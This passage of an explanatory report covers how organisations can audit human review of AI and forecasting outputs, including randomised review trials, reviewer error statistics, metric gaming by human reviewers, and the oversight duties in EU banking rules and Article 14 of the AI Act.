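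However, a planner who learns that the software halves every correction may enter 120 units to get 60. The company can discourage this by saving the figure each planner enters and scoring the planner on it, so that exaggeration lowers the score.

### Assigning cases to review at random

Scoring both versions doesn't work when a correction changes the outcome, as when a doctor treats a patient whom the software considered low-risk. The company or hospital can instead randomly assign some cases to human review, let the system's output stand in the others, and compare the outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, including in ways nobody recorded.

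This can require a very large trial if reviewers change few outputs. In an invented example, software recommends which patients a nurse should phone after they leave hospital, and nurses change the recommendation for 400 of 4,000 patients. Among those 400, following the nurses' changes lowers the share who return to hospital from 30% to 20%.

If the hospital randomly assigns half of the 4,000 patients to review, the two groups' return rates should differ by only one percentage point, because nurses change the recommendation for one patient in ten. If about 15% of all patients return, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the trial would probably fail to detect the benefit. The hospital could instead have nurses review every case, then toss a coin for each of the 400 changed recommendations to decide whether to follow the nurse or the software. The expected difference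 would then be ten points, with a standard error of about 4.3. The car parts retailer's trial used this approach by having some stores ignore the buyers' overrides.

The more sensitive trial is harder to defend ethically, because a nurse has considered each of the 400 patients and disagreed with the software, and the hospital ignores the nurse half the time. This might be acceptable when there is real doubt about who is right and a mistake would do little lasting harm, but it would be unacceptable if the nurse had spotted a wrong dose.

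Reviewers in such a trial need the power to exempt any case they consider dangerous, and an independent committee should approve the trial and be able to stop it. But if nurses exempt the cases where they are most confident, the trial will probably underestimate the value of their corrections. The law may forbid acting on a system's output without human review.

A hospital that can't justify withholding reviews or corrections can still compare ways of reviewing. It could randomly assign cases to one reviewer or two, or to an ordinary or a longer review. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest experiments of this type, such as testing which explanations of an AI system's output help overseers most. These comparisons don't show whether review is better than no review, but every case still gets reviewed.

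### Too few cases and too many comparisons

Reviewers' error counts can differ by chance, so scoring their corrections may not be enough to rank them. In the billing department's March sample, which had 120 corrections from each of five reviewers, one reviewer introduced 11 serious errors, while the average was about six. If all five were equally careful, at least one would still introduce 11 or more about one time in six.

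The auditor can shrink a reviewer's error rate towards the group average, much as the formula shrinks a planner's correction. This reviewer introduced an error in 9.2% of corrections, compared with 5.2% for the group. Checking only 120 corrections leaves an uncertainty of about two percentage points. If reviewers' true rates also have a standard deviation of two points, the best estimate is halfway between the two figures, at about 7%. Before disciplining anyone, the company should check more of the reviewer's work or give all five reviewers the same batch of drafts.

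Splitting the results in several ways can also produce false alarms. With two sizes, two directions, five reviewers and two topics, there are 40 groups to test. Even if the groups did not really differ, tests at the usual 5% level would flag two of them on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The auditor should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance and treat any other difference as an idea to test on the next month's data.

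### Patterns that expire

A software update can make a reliable pattern of corrections out of date. Suppose software forecasts sales of 100 units every December, actual sales are 130, and a planner always adds 30. The log shows years of perfect corrections. If a new version of the software forecasts 130 and the planner still adds 30 out of habit, the final forecast is 30 units too high. A rule that accepts all this planner's December increases would now make the forecasts worse.

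The company should therefore record the system's version with every output and recheck its rules after each update. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to test, including whether to repeat tests after updates or staff changes. A reasonable compromise is to score a small sample after every update and repeat the full audit only if the results have changed.

Frequent updates also limit which rules are worth having. If the billing company gets a new model every three months and needs two months to confirm a pattern, it can use the pattern for only one month. A prompt that lists deleted dates and amounts will probably still be useful with the next model, but a formula fitted to the old model's mistakes may not be.

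### Edits made for the auditor

Reviewers who know that managers count their edits can make more of them. Suppose the billing company announces that changing too few drafts is a sign of carelessness. In May, the number and types of AI errors are the same as in March, but reviewers change 4,500 drafts instead of 3,000. The extra 1,500 edits replace "Hi" with "Hello". The correction rate rises from 30% to 45%, but reviewers still catch 55% of planted errors, weighted by type.

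The token edits can also mislead an auditor who looks for missed errors only in unchanged replies. If 4% of the replies with a new greeting contain a serious error, the edits move 60 missed errors from the unchanged group to the changed one. The estimated number of errors in unchanged replies falls from 280 to 220, although customers still receive the same number of errors. The auditor therefore needs to count the errors left in all final replies.

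Giving reviewers a target for leaving outputs unchanged can do similar damage. If Kraft Heinz rewarded planners for a high share of unadjusted forecasts, they could meet the target without checking the forecasts. A company should instead reward reviewers for the errors they remove minus the errors they introduce, and keep the timing of planted errors unpredictable.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that preserve the appearance of control while weakening it in practice. It recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers were able to change the outcome. The last check is easy to forget, but a software fault can send the customer the original draft even after a reviewer has corrected it perfectly.

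### What EU law requires organisations to measure

*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), the Capital Requirements Regulation, already requires banks that have permission to use their own models to rate borrowers to carry out part of this audit. These ratings help determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans.

Under Article 172(3), a bank must document when staff may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process and who may approve this. It must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the loans with overridden ratings perform, including the results for each responsible person. A 2024 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, changed the first paragraph of the article but not these duties.

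The duty covers inputs because a loan officer can change a rating by changing the income figure entered into the model. A log that compared only the model's output with the final rating would not show this change.

The analysis for each person will often rest on very few defaults. Suppose an officer moves 200 borrowers from a grade with an expected default rate of 4% to one with an expected rate of 2%, and five of them default. The model's grade implied eight defaults and the officer's implied four, so the officer's ratings look better. But if the model was right, there was still about a 19% chance of five or fewer defaults.

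Article 172(3) doesn't specify a performance measure or a minimum number of loans. It also doesn't require the bank to compare the new rating with the original, separate upgrades from downgrades, or check the ratings that staff left alone. A bank could therefore follow its wording without learning how many bad ratings its staff missed. Separating upgrades from downgrades would be particularly useful because a better rating usually lowers the capital a bank must hold, which gives the bank a reason to favour upgrades. Supervisors also apply technical standards from the European Commission (2022) when they assess banks' internal ratings.

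Article 14 of the AI Act is much broader but requires less measurement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its outputs, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how well they do this. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

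| | Article 172(3), bank ratings | Article 14, high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to override the system | The bank decides when staff may do so | Required |
| Record of each override | Required | Not required by this article |
| Results of overridden cases | Required, including by person | Not required |
| Size and direction of overrides | Not required | Not required |
| Errors in unchanged outputs | Not required | Not required |
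| Share of errors that people catch | Not required | Not required |
| When it applies | Now | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 14 doesn't apply yet because the EU postponed it in July 2026. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes AI for credit assessment among these, so some bank models could fall under both provisions. The date for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover is 2 August 2028.

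Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has received adequate training or whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers missed most errors. The auditor can instead observe whether overseers detect errors and override the right outputs, which takes more money and expertise. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people when the checklist gives an unclear result.

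An organisation that already keeps a correction log can do much of this testing during normal work by planting errors and checking a sample of unchanged outputs. The Commission's planned guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 could recommend these checks. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, organisations could justify almost any form of oversight as compliant.
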